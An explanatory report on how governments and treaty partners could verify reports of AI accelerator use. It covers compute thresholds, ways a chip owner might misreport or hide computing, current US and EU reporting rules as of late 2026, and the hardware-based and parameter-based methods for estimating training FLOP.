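# Verifying reports of AI accelerator use for compute governance

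## What is a report of accelerator use, and what must it prove?

A report of accelerator use, or usage report, records how much computing an AI chip or a cluster of AI chips did over a stated period. Sometimes it also records where the chips were, who was using them and what for. Companies already keep such records for budgeting and billing. Large AI projects need a great deal of computing, so a government or treaty partner may ask for these records to find out who is running one, or to have a rival prove that it is not.

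Accelerators are chips specialised for AI calculations. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia sells to data centres and the tensor processing units (TPUs) that Google designs. They mostly multiply and add numbers with a fractional part, and each multiplication or addition counts as one floating-point operation (FLOP). A FLOP is a unit of work, so a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The specification for each model of accelerator gives its peak speed. Real workloads fall short of the peak because the chip spends part of its time waiting for data from its memory or from other chips. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a workload achieves.

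Most AI work on accelerators is either training or inference. During training, the developer's software adjusts a model's numerical weights in many small steps until the model performs well. During inference, the finished model answers requests. Training a leading model takes thousands of connected chips, which constantly exchange data for weeks or months. Inference requires much less data exchange between chips and can run on scattered machines.

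### Why governments count computing

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) names four properties that make computing convenient to govern. Large clusters are detectable because they fill buildings and draw a lot of power. They are excludable because a government can keep someone away from a physical chip, whereas copies of data, code and trained models spread easily. A few companies dominate the supply chain. Computing is also quantifiable. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives much the same list and says that a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, manufactures roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Other inputs are worse measures. Electricity has too many uses besides AI, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues observe in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), and data and algorithms take up so little physical space that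 accounting for them would be far more intrusive.

Usage reports depend on quantifying computing, which may not always be easy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes computing as something people can "easily" measure, report and verify. That seems fair for the number of chips in a building and their peak speed, but it is much less obviously true of what the chips did last month. Shavit pointed out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early design for monitoring training, that even at a known facility there is no easily observable difference between training a model for social benefit and training one for crime. The hardware is the same, and at most the code and the data differ.

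The idea that developers should back their computing figures with evidence goes back at least to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020). The paper called for developers to make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements that outsiders can assess with evidence and argument. One of its ten recommendations was that at least one laboratory should measure the computing behind a single project in great detail and report on whether others could do the same. At the time there was no standard way to count. Developers mixed number formats of 8, 16, 32 and 64 bits, which make different demands on the hardware although each operation counts as one FLOP. They also combined different kinds of machine and built on models already trained elsewhere. The paper described a check that later proposals have developed much further, in which an auditor who notices that an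 organisation has more computing power than it reported using on a project can ask about the rest. It did not call for everyone to report comprehensively, because of the cost and because it was unclear who should see the figures. In a later commentary, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, still found no generally accepted standard for recording the use of computing, and contrasted this with the common accounting principles that companies share for money.

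### A cluster near a legal threshold

Take an owner with 20,000 accelerators, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s. Ninety days contain 7,776,000 seconds, so the most that this cluster can do in 90 days is

20,000 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 7,776,000 s ≈ 1.56 × 10^26 FLOP.

At 40% utilisation, the 20,000 chips perform 6.2 × 10^25 operations. At about 64%, they pass 10^26, which some laws use as a threshold for duties on developers. If all of the work went into training one model, the reported utilisation determines whether the owner crosses that threshold. An inspector visiting the building could not tell the two cases apart by counting chips.

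The total also depends on the dates and the chip count in the report. At a steady 40% utilisation, the same cluster crosses 10^26 on day 145. With some 12,000 more accelerators at the same utilisation, the owner would cross it within the 90 days.

The size is realistic, though no longer unusual. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs (Petrie and Aarne, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, 2025), and China's DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips in 56 days. By early 2025, frontier projects were nearing hundreds of thousands of chips, according to Baker and colleagues.

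### What an owner can claim

A full report on the example cluster would contain six kinds of claim. Many real reports contain only one or two of them.

| Claim | Entry in the example | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, at 40% utilisation | Whether the total passes a threshold |
| Period | 1 July to 28 September | Whether a reader can add reports together without gaps or double counting |
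| Chip identity | Serial numbers of 20,000 accelerators | Whether two reports describe the same chips |
| Location | One data centre, with its address | Whose rules apply, and where an inspector should go |
| User | The customer who rented the chips | Who owes the legal duties |
| Type of work | Training of one language model | Whether a rule about training applies at all |

Opinions differ on how hard it is to verify such claims. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says outsiders can verify, now or in the near future, the amount of computing, its split between training and inference, and the location of the chips. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists verifying the location of chips and the nature of their workloads as open problems. Both views may be right, because a method that satisfies a regulator dealing with a cooperative company could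 fail against a hostile state.

Type of work is the most demanding entry in the table, because a verifier can't check a report that only puts the word "training" beside a number. The declarations Baker and colleagues have in mind would include model weights, training and usage data, the training code and even intermediate results of the computation, all under technical protection to preserve the owner's secrets.

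### Prover, verifier and two kinds of cheater

The literature borrows the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover is the party whose computing is in question and who wants others to believe the report. The verifier must decide whether to believe it. In domestic oversight, as Shavit describes it, the prover is a company and the verifier is its own government, which can demand records and impose civil or criminal penalties. Between countries, the prover may be a state, and the verifier is then another state or an international body. Nuclear arms control has precedents for both kinds of verifier. The United States and the Soviet Union checked each other directly, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects as a third party.

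The amount of evidence a verifier needs depends on the kind of cheating it fears. Cryptographers used to consider mainly two kinds of participant, those who follow the rules but may be curious about the others' secrets, and those who may break any rule at any time. In 2007, Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* proposed a more realistic participant between these two, the covert adversary, who is willing to cheat in any way but fears being caught. According to the survey *Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing* (2023), honest participants facing such an adversary only need to detect cheating with a given probability, rather than make it impossible, on the assumption that the risk of a fine or a lost reputation is enough to deter it.

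Shavit assumes such a prover, one who will break a rule on training only if it can still appear compliant. This assumption makes inspection by sampling worthwhile. Suppose the owner in the example tampers with 200 of the 20,000 chips, and an inspector examines 300 chips at random. The inspector has about a 95% chance of examining at least one altered chip. If the owner needs to alter only 20 chips, the chance drops to about 26%, so cheating that requires only a few machines is much harder to catch. Petrie and Aarne add that a company might report a small number of altered devices as lost. For a sense of scale, they cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees helped make the changes that let cars wrongly pass tests. They think a state could put hundreds of specialists on a covert effort.

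*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) distinguishes "covertly adversarial" settings from "openly adversarial" ones, in which attackers spend very heavily and do not care who finds out. A country that has decided to leave a treaty is the obvious example of an open cheater. A tamper-evident casing, which shows signs of interference afterwards, is enough against a covert cheater, but for an open one Petrie and Aarne want a casing that responds to tampering by permanently disabling the accelerator.

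A usage report is of little help against a party that cheats openly, because it describes past computing and the owner can stop sending it. But Baker and colleagues note that a verifier may presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, and an agreement can make the refusal itself a violation. How other states then respond is a matter of enforcement, which evidence cannot settle.

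### Four ways a report can fail

A report is false if its content was wrong from the start, for example if the owner writes 40% when the chips ran at 64%. The owner may be lying, or may have counted the work differently. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes an operator who declares a training run at 10^25 FLOP when the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25, an honest discrepancy of 50%. Chips often repeat part of a calculation to save memory, and the operator had not counted the repeats. In the 20,000-chip example, going from 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP to the threshold takes an increase of about 61%. Ordinary differences in counting are therefore nearly large enough to hide that increase, and they give a cheater who is caught a plausible excuse.

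A report is altered if it was right at its source and someone changed it before it reached the verifier. For example, the chip's own counter may be correct, but a program on the server that hosts the chip lowers the figure before sending it on. Digital signatures are the usual remedy. The device signs the record with a secret key, and any later change makes the signature invalid. But a signature doesn't show that the record was correct when the device signed it. If someone resets the counter inside the chip, one of the attacks that Petrie and Aarne consider, the device will sign a false report, and the signature will be valid.

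A report can be genuine, correctly signed and accurate when it was made, but out of date when the verifier reads it. A list of 20,000 chips at one address may be correct on 1 July and wrong by August, after the owner sells 2,000 of them or moves them abroad. An owner can also deliberately resend July's report in October as if it were current. A reliable date on the report exposes this deception, but does not show what has changed since July.

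Finally, a report can be missing. An owner may never declare a cluster, or may declare it but leave out a job that ran on it. Gaps can also have innocent causes. Meta's Llama 3 training run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and hardware faults accounted for most of the unexpected interruptions. A verifier that treated every gap in a large cluster's logs as a violation would accuse owners who had complied.

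### Why accuracy and completeness need different checks

Baker and colleagues, who started from an IAEA framework, require declarations to be correct and complete. To test correctness, a verifier starts from a record, such as a declared training run, and checks whether the declared chips actually performed it and produced the declared result. The verifier has something definite to examine, and the prover can supply more detail on request. To test completeness, the verifier has to start from the machines, or from the world at large, and look for activity that has no record, because accurate reports on every declared job don't rule out an undeclared one.

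The owner in the example could use either weakness to hide the same 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the difference between the compute used at 40% utilisation and the threshold. If the report gives one total for the cluster, the owner has to falsify it, which a trustworthy meter on the chips would reveal. If the report lists jobs, the owner can omit one and describe the rest truthfully. Re-running parts of the listed jobs would confirm them but not reveal the omitted one. Finding that job requires something like compute accounting, which compares the declared jobs with everything the chips did or could have done.

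Baker and colleagues divide verification into four parts. The first two concern what the prover has declared: whether the work happened as stated, and whether it complies with the rules. These are separate because an owner can truthfully report a forbidden training run. The other two concern what the prover has not declared, which could be hidden work on known clusters or entire hidden clusters. Researchers often take on one part at a time. For example, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses how a prover can show that no undeclared workloads ran on a particular cluster, and explicitly leaves aside whether the declared ones were permissible.

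Checking that reports are complete is manageable only for workloads above a certain size. Nobody proposes to find every AI chip, which would mean looking in homes and small laboratories. Baker and colleagues consider only work that would occupy thousands of high-end chips for several months. An owner would have to hide a lot of hardware to do work on that scale without declaring it. In the example, an owner with no declared chips would need about 32,000 hidden accelerators at 40% utilisation to reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

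A determined cheater will choose whichever of the four parts has the weakest check, so Baker and colleagues estimate that the overall chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance of catching it in that part. They note an exception for violations split between parts. An owner could run 5 × 10^25 FLOP of hidden work on declared chips and another 5 × 10^25 on an undeclared cluster, staying below 10^26 in each place but reaching it in total. They suggest adding a buffer, such as having each check look for violations half the size that the rule forbids, though this would require finer measurements and mean dealing with more false alarms.

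## Who must report accelerator use today, and who checks?

None of the main US and EU rules in force in December 2026 requires the owner of a cluster to report how much computing its accelerators did each month. Most deal with sales (who bought chips and where the chips went) or with customers (who rents computing from a data centre). Reports of use itself are rare, and they cover the training of individual models.

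For the cluster of 20,000 accelerators discussed earlier, a sales report would show that a company bought 20,000 chips for a certain address. A customer report would name the company that rents them. Neither would show the chips' utilisation, which determined whether the training run crossed 10^26 FLOP.

In the United States most reports go to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls.

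| Duty in force | Subject | Who reports to whom | What, and how often | Who else checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Use | Developer to European Commission | That training has passed or will pass 10^25 FLOP; once per model | Commission can demand documents and test the model |
| California's SB 53 | Use, as a trigger only | Developer to the public and a state office | Safety plans and incidents, but no computing total | No routine check of the computing |
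| US foundry rule, January 2025 | Sales | Chip designers and foundries to BIS | Chips made for certain designers; quarterly | BIS |
| US conditions on sales to China, January 2026 | Sales and customers | Exporter to BIS | Chip specifications, sales volumes, expected remote users; with each licence application | A US laboratory tests chips; BIS confirms other entries |
| US remote access rule, November 2026: five countries | Sales | Exporter to BIS | Parties, destinations, quantities; monthly | BIS |
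| US remote access rule, November 2026: recommender systems | Customers | Company relying on the exemption to BIS | Customer, capacity supplied, checks made | BIS |

### Three American attempts that lapsed

Under President Biden, the United States came closest to a general duty to report accelerator use. Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Developers had to tell the government if they were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, and had to describe their security measures and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Anyone who acquired or possessed a very large cluster also had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

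The order set the initial threshold for clusters at a theoretical peak of 10^20 FLOP/s in one data centre with fast internal connections. That is 100,000 of the chips in the example. An owner of 20,000 would not have had to report the cluster, but a developer who used it for a run of more than 10^26 operations would have had to report the run. The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose requiring American cloud companies to file customer reports on foreign customers who trained large models.

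In September 2024 BIS proposed a timetable for the first two duties. Each quarter, a company would have told BIS whether it planned to train a model or acquire a cluster above the relevant threshold within the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. All the information would have come from the company. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and BIS never finalized the proposal.

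The third attempt used export controls, and so reached data centres abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions, and let operators apply to become a "Data Center Validated End User". Approved operators could receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, they had to meet security conditions, report to BIS at intervals and accept visits from officials. This was probably the most useful of the three arrangements for a verifier, because operators could lose their approval and officials could inspect their data centres.

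Hardly anyone had to comply with the rule. It took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies generally had until 15 May to comply (Hogan Lovells, 2025), and in May BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The formal repeal came only in November 2026. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), it abolished the data-centre programme but left in place an older, more general programme for validated end users.

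### What developers must report about training

The EU AI Act contains the clearest duty now in force that concerns actual use. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the computing used to train a general-purpose model passes 10^25 FLOP, or after the developer learns that it will. At 40% utilisation, the example cluster would pass this threshold on day 15. The law presumes that a model above the threshold carries "systemic risk", which brings further duties on testing, security and incidents, but the developer can argue that its model is an exception.

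The notice is due once for each model. The developer calculates the total itself, either from the chips and hours it used or from the size of the model and its training data. It must also keep technical documentation that includes the computing and time used for training, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines, and it can demand more information or evaluate the model. The Commission can therefore question a figure, but it does not regularly receive records from the chips or the data centre to check the figure against. A developer that wrongly calculates its total as 9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold, sends no notice at all.

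American states use the amount of computing only to decide which developers their laws cover. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, applies to developers who have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. They must publish information about the model when they release it and report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. California does not ask any of them to report how much computing they used. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same threshold.

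### What sellers must report about chips

Most companies that design AI chips send their designs to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for others, and another company may package and test the result. BIS wrote its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) to help foundries and packagers determine whether a chip is subject to export controls. The rule also requires designers and foundries to supply, between them, quarterly reports to BIS on advanced chips made for designers that BIS has not individually approved. These reports cover manufacture and sale, so they might expose a design company acting as a front for a restricted buyer, but they contain nothing about what the chips later compute.

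The conditions on sales to China go further. Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed it would refuse any licence to send advanced accelerators there. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips, provided the exporter certifies a long list of facts. Three groups of these facts matter for usage reports.

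The first group concerns the product. The exporter must give the chip's performance figures and the number of units it has shipped to American customers. It must also show that the computing capacity of that product it sends to China and Macau is no more than half of what it has shipped within the United States. An independent laboratory confirms the performance figures before the chips leave. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and hold no financial stake in any party to the sale. It can test a representative sample from a batch.

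The second group covers remote users of the chips. The exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users who are in, or have their headquarters or ultimate parent in, any of eight places, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It must also describe how the buyer will screen customers, and confirm that no military or intelligence user will get remote access. The last group covers models trained on the chips. If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that nobody will pass on the weights of these models to an undisclosed user without permission from BIS.

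These three kinds of claim get very different scrutiny. A laboratory with no stake in the sale measures the chips. The list of remote users comes from the buyer or another party to the sale, who may have reasons to shorten it. It names *intended* users at the time of the application, so it can be out of date by the time the machines are running. BIS says it will "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" by any methods it thinks appropriate, but doesn't say which methods could confirm who logs in to a data centre in China. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year and 28.3 extra hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes per application. That seems very little time for a document that has to describe a foreign data centre's physical security and name its customers.

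These conditions may now produce few reports, because Nvidia said in its latest earnings call that it had stopped selling licensed H200 chips to China (Maggie Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, December 2026).

### The November 2026 rule on rented computing

Companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the best American chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in other countries. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export regulations, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). As demand moved abroad, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), and data centres there sold computing capacity to Chinese customers.

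The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, which binds companies at once while the agency is still taking comments. It took effect on 19 November 2026, when it was published in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Its text calls AI "Super Intelligence", as a presidential order now requires.

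The rule applies mainly to the seller. A company needs a licence to export or re-export advanced chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if it has "knowledge" that they are going to a data centre anywhere outside the United States that provides a significant volume of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. There are some two dozen such countries, including China. A customer of the data centre also counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered in any of these places.

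#### How much is 12 million TPP?

The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip speed in US export rules. To calculate it, one takes the chip's peak rate of combined multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, doubles it because each step contains two operations, and multiplies by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives

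989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832 TPP.

On 8-bit numbers the chip is twice as fast, and the TPP comes out the same. The limit is therefore

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s.

BIS does not convert the limit into a number of chips. The figure of 758 comes from the National Law Review, which also calculates that five Nvidia racks, each with 72 of the newer B200 chips, would exceed the limit. The example cluster of 20,000 chips has 320 million TPP if each chip's peak of 10^15 FLOP/s is for 16-bit numbers. Renting out less than 4% of it to a Chinese company would reach the limit.

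This ceiling is low compared with the thresholds in the laws on developers. A customer that rented 12 million TPP for a full year, at 40% utilisation on 16-bit numbers, would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is just below the EU's notification threshold and less than a tenth of California's threshold.

But TPP measures capacity, counting the chips a customer can access whether they are busy or idle. Because of this, an operator can compare its contracts with the limit without metering anything, and a report in TPP does not show how much computing took place.

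The rule adds up capacity across "linked data centres", meaning sites that share resources and balance work between them over a physical or digital network. An operator can't avoid the limit by giving a customer 400 H100s in each of two buildings that operate as a single pool. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds that the rule does not clearly settle whether an operator must also add up the capacity rented by unrelated customers. For example, if two Chinese companies each rent 500 H100s from the same operator, each has about 7.9 million TPP and together they have 15.8 million.

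#### What the exporter must find out

An exporter that wants to show it lacked knowledge must ask the data centre how it screens its customers and be able to give BIS the answer. The screening must check whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer, and it must look beyond the customer who signs the contract. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the exporter needs a licence if it has reason to know that the data centre is serving, for example, a Singaporean company that trains models for a Chinese one or simply provides models to it.

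If the data centre cannot or will not supply this information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use, unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping. In export law, "knowledge" already included awareness of a high probability of such use, and the new presumption means that an exporter can no longer protect itself by not asking.

The presumption works well against missing reports but much less well against false ones. A data centre might hand over a complete customer file that lists a Chinese company's subsidiary as an independent local firm. The exporter would then hold the papers that BIS expects and could ship unless something else made it suspicious. The January conditions require an independent laboratory to check the exporter's claims, but law firms' detailed accounts of the November rule describe no third-party check of customer files.

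#### Duties after the sale

Earlier controls mostly applied when chips were shipped. Under the new rule, a data centre that bought its chips lawfully needs a licence if it later starts to provide more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies, even if the chips have not moved. BIS treats the change of use as a transfer. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that exporters who ship without a licence must warn the recipient about this rule in a notice and keep a record of the notice. The warning makes it harder for an operator to claim it did not know the rule, but the operator still has to notice the change of use and report it against its own interest.

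Operators that were already serving restricted companies on a large scale before publication have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Applying by then is not enough. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer point out that this part of the rule doesn't define "significant volume of compute power", so an operator below 12 million TPP can't be entirely sure that it doesn't need a licence.

#### Two new reports

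The rule exempts computing that a customer uses only for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that ranks products for an online shop or chooses posts for a social network. The system must be designed and used exclusively to rank, filter or suggest things to users. The exemption doesn't apply if the system generates text, images, video or software, or contains a model that does. A company that relies on the exemption must file an online report with BIS, naming the restricted customer and listing the aggregate TPP provided and the checks the company carried out.

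This is the closest thing in the rule to a report on type of work, and it is hard to check because the same accelerators can rank videos in the morning and train a language model at night. BIS can look up the customer's name and the contracted capacity in the operator's records, but the word "exclusively" covers every job that ran. The exemption itself is also in some doubt. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that, according to the rule's preamble, operators serving recommender systems need a licence after 90 days, and it advises companies to confirm that the exemption is available before they rely on it.

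The other new report covers sales. BIS now requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Chips for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports each month's transactions by the first business day of the next month. The report lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. Over time, these reports could give BIS a fairly good list of how many chips each American company has in those five countries, at least on the day of delivery.

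#### What lawyers dispute

BIS says part of the ban on renting is not new. It now interprets its 2023 rule against exports "for an entity" headquartered in China as having always covered data centres where such a company was the main remote user, with more than half of the computing. It has invited companies that understood the rule differently to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls these claims about past deployments contestable.

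WilmerHale raises a more basic doubt about whether BIS has the power to regulate a service that foreign companies provide with chips they already own. BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently believing that it needed new authority from Congress to do so. If a court agreed that BIS lacked this power, sellers might still have to screen data centres before shipping, but the duties on operators after the sale would be at risk of being struck down.

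The new rule also does not cover chips in American data centres, because they have never left the country. Under its terms, a Chinese company could rent the same capacity in Virginia that it can no longer easily rent in Malaysia. This gap may matter less in practice because American authorities can easily subpoena an American operator, but someone would first have to suspect the operator.

### The Chip Security Act

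The November rule relies on paperwork to find out where chips are and who uses them. The Chip Security Act would add a technical or physical check on chips' location. In early December 2026 it was not yet law, but it was likely to pass because congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill.

The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, a week after a Senate vote to begin debate had failed, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Negotiators then worked on a joint text. Eastland, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, reported that Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee and the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, had agreed on 3 December to include the Chip Security Act. The sources expected the text within days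 and said that the bill had changed little. Both chambers still had to pass the package, as they have every year for half a century.

The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require that advanced chips sent abroad have a mechanism for showing whether someone has diverted them to a country such as China. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March, which allows software, firmware, hardware or physical measures. Commerce could have chips prove their location by exchanging timed signals, or it could accept periodic on-site audits and inventories. Commerce would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, and would only have to require what is practicable with the techniques available at the time.

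Rehman, who says she has no legal background, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, so an owner could move incriminating hardware before the inspectors arrive. The quoted wording does allow this, but it would not stop Commerce from requiring surprise visits in its own regulations. Whichever mechanism Commerce chose, the bill would produce reports about where chips are, so a report could confirm that an H100 is at its licensed address in Singapore without showing who is using it.

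Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had argued that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. In the same week as Scott's approval, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software. The software can track the location of processors for audits by the US government. This makes Nvidia a source of location reports before any law requires them, and Nvidia has a commercial interest in what they show.

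## How is accelerator use measured, and how far can the figures be trusted?

A developer who must tell the European Commission whether a model has passed 10^25 FLOP can work out the total from the chips or from the model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) explains both methods and their weaknesses. Outside experts wrote the study for the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), and the Commission has not adopted its conclusions.

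### Two calculations

The hardware-based method multiplies four numbers:

training FLOP = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds of training

For the example cluster at 40% utilisation, this gave 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The chip count and dates are in the owner's business records, and the peak is on the manufacturer's data sheet. Utilisation is less certain, usually between 20% and 60% for language model training, so a verifier who knew everything else about this cluster could only place the total between 3.1 × 10^25 and 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

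The parameter-based method ignores the chips. A model's parameters are its adjustable weights, and its training text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model first makes a prediction (the forward pass), which takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The software then works out how to adjust the parameters (the backward pass), which costs about twice as much. That makes six operations per parameter for each token:

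training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 26 trillion tokens, would need

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2.6 × 10^13) ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP,

or about what the example cluster does in 90 days. This assumes a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters for every token.

The short formula leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the texts. For Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation. The hardware method also gives a plausible result, since Meta's 16,384 H100s would need about 67 days at 40% utilisation to do 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

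The methods don't always agree so well. Erben and colleagues report that they typically differed by a factor of 1.4, with a wide spread, across 23 models whose developers had published enough details. Earlier research they cite found differences of up to a factor of two when some inputs had to be guessed. A factor of two would raise the estimate for the example cluster from 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP to well past 10^26.

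Close agreement can also be meaningless. Erben and colleagues describe utilisation as the number of tokens the cluster processed per second, divided by the most it could have processed with that model. That maximum is roughly chips × peak ÷ (6 × parameters). When this utilisation goes into the hardware formula, the chips and the peak cancel out:

chips × peak × seconds × (tokens per second × 6 × parameters) ÷ (chips × peak) = 6 × parameters × tokens

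The developer has then submitted the same calculation twice. If it understates the number of tokens, both totals shrink and still match. The utilisation figure is a real check only if it comes from something other than the developer's account of the model, such as a counter on the chip or an electricity meter.

### What belongs in the total

Chips also perform computation that isn't part of training the final model. Suppose the owner of the example cluster abandons a training run after 15 days and spends the other 75 on a new one. The hardware total for the 90 days is still 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, but the parameter formula gives only 5.2 × 10^25 for the released model.

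Erben and colleagues would count operations that change the final model's parameters and those that produce training signals specific to that model. They would leave out failed experiments, discarded versions, data preparation and most work on producing artificial training data.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes counting nearly everything that goes into developing a model, because a developer near a threshold could otherwise move work into an exempt category. It gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek reported as costing less than $6 million, a figure that left out the training of R1, a stronger DeepSeek model whose outputs helped to improve V3. The paper would exempt work that only reduces risks to society, such as removing abuse material from the training data, and resources that others have released for free.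 Because a developer could publish a half-trained model and then download it as a free resource, the paper suggests still counting anything that the same developer released in the previous six months or so.

The broad rule is easier to verify because a verifier can compare the total for everything that ran with what the chips could have done. The narrow rule requires deciding whether each job counts. Erben and colleagues recognize this problem and advise against excluding particular techniques, because measurements on a chip can't distinguish them. That advice is hard to reconcile with their own list of exclusions.

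Sparse models cause a different kind of disagreement. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters to process each token, so the formula should include only those active parameters. If a model has 400 billion parameters and uses 50 billion for each token, the correct compute total is an eighth of what its full size suggests. An outsider who knows only the full size will overestimate the compute, and a developer can underreport it by understating the active share.

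Number formats matter too, because an H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. If the example chips trained with 8-bit numbers and reached 40% of the 8-bit peak, they would perform 1.24 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days and cross the 10^26 threshold. An owner who entered the 16-bit peak in the formula would report half that total. Erben and colleagues recommend counting every operation equally, whatever its format. If a chip mixes formats and nobody can separate the operations by format, they recommend using the peak for the smallest format, which tends to overstate the total.

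Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by having its own attempts scored, is probably the hardest case. Generating those attempts takes a forward pass for each token, or about two operations per parameter. If the model generates four tokens for every one it later trains on, the total per training token is 6 + (4 × 2) = 14 operations per parameter. A developer who applied the usual formula to the training tokens alone would miss more than half of the computing. The hardware method includes generation automatically. Erben and colleagues would count it as well, but they had little data because most developers have not published how they divide computing between the stages of training.

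### Checking a declared total

Erben and colleagues mainly recommend that regulators use the hardware-based method, because it works for any training technique and reveals less about a model than its size and amount of training data do. Under their draft guidance, however, developers would report totals from both methods, and the two would be combined using the harmonic mean, an average that lies closer to the smaller number. They would treat a difference of more than a factor of ten between the totals as evidence of a violation.

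That is a generous margin. Take a developer whose chips performed 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU threshold. It reports this hardware total honestly but understates its training data, so that the parameter formula gives 5 × 10^24. The harmonic mean is

2 × (20 × 5) ÷ (20 + 5) = 8, in units of 10^24 FLOP,

which is below the threshold, and a factor of four would not set off the alarm. A careful regulator would still ask questions, since honest estimates rarely differ that much, and the AI Act lets it demand the inputs. But if the developer falsified both sets of inputs consistently, the comparison would reveal nothing. Erben and colleagues concede that it can't detect fraudulent reporting, and that direct verification would need access to the hardware.

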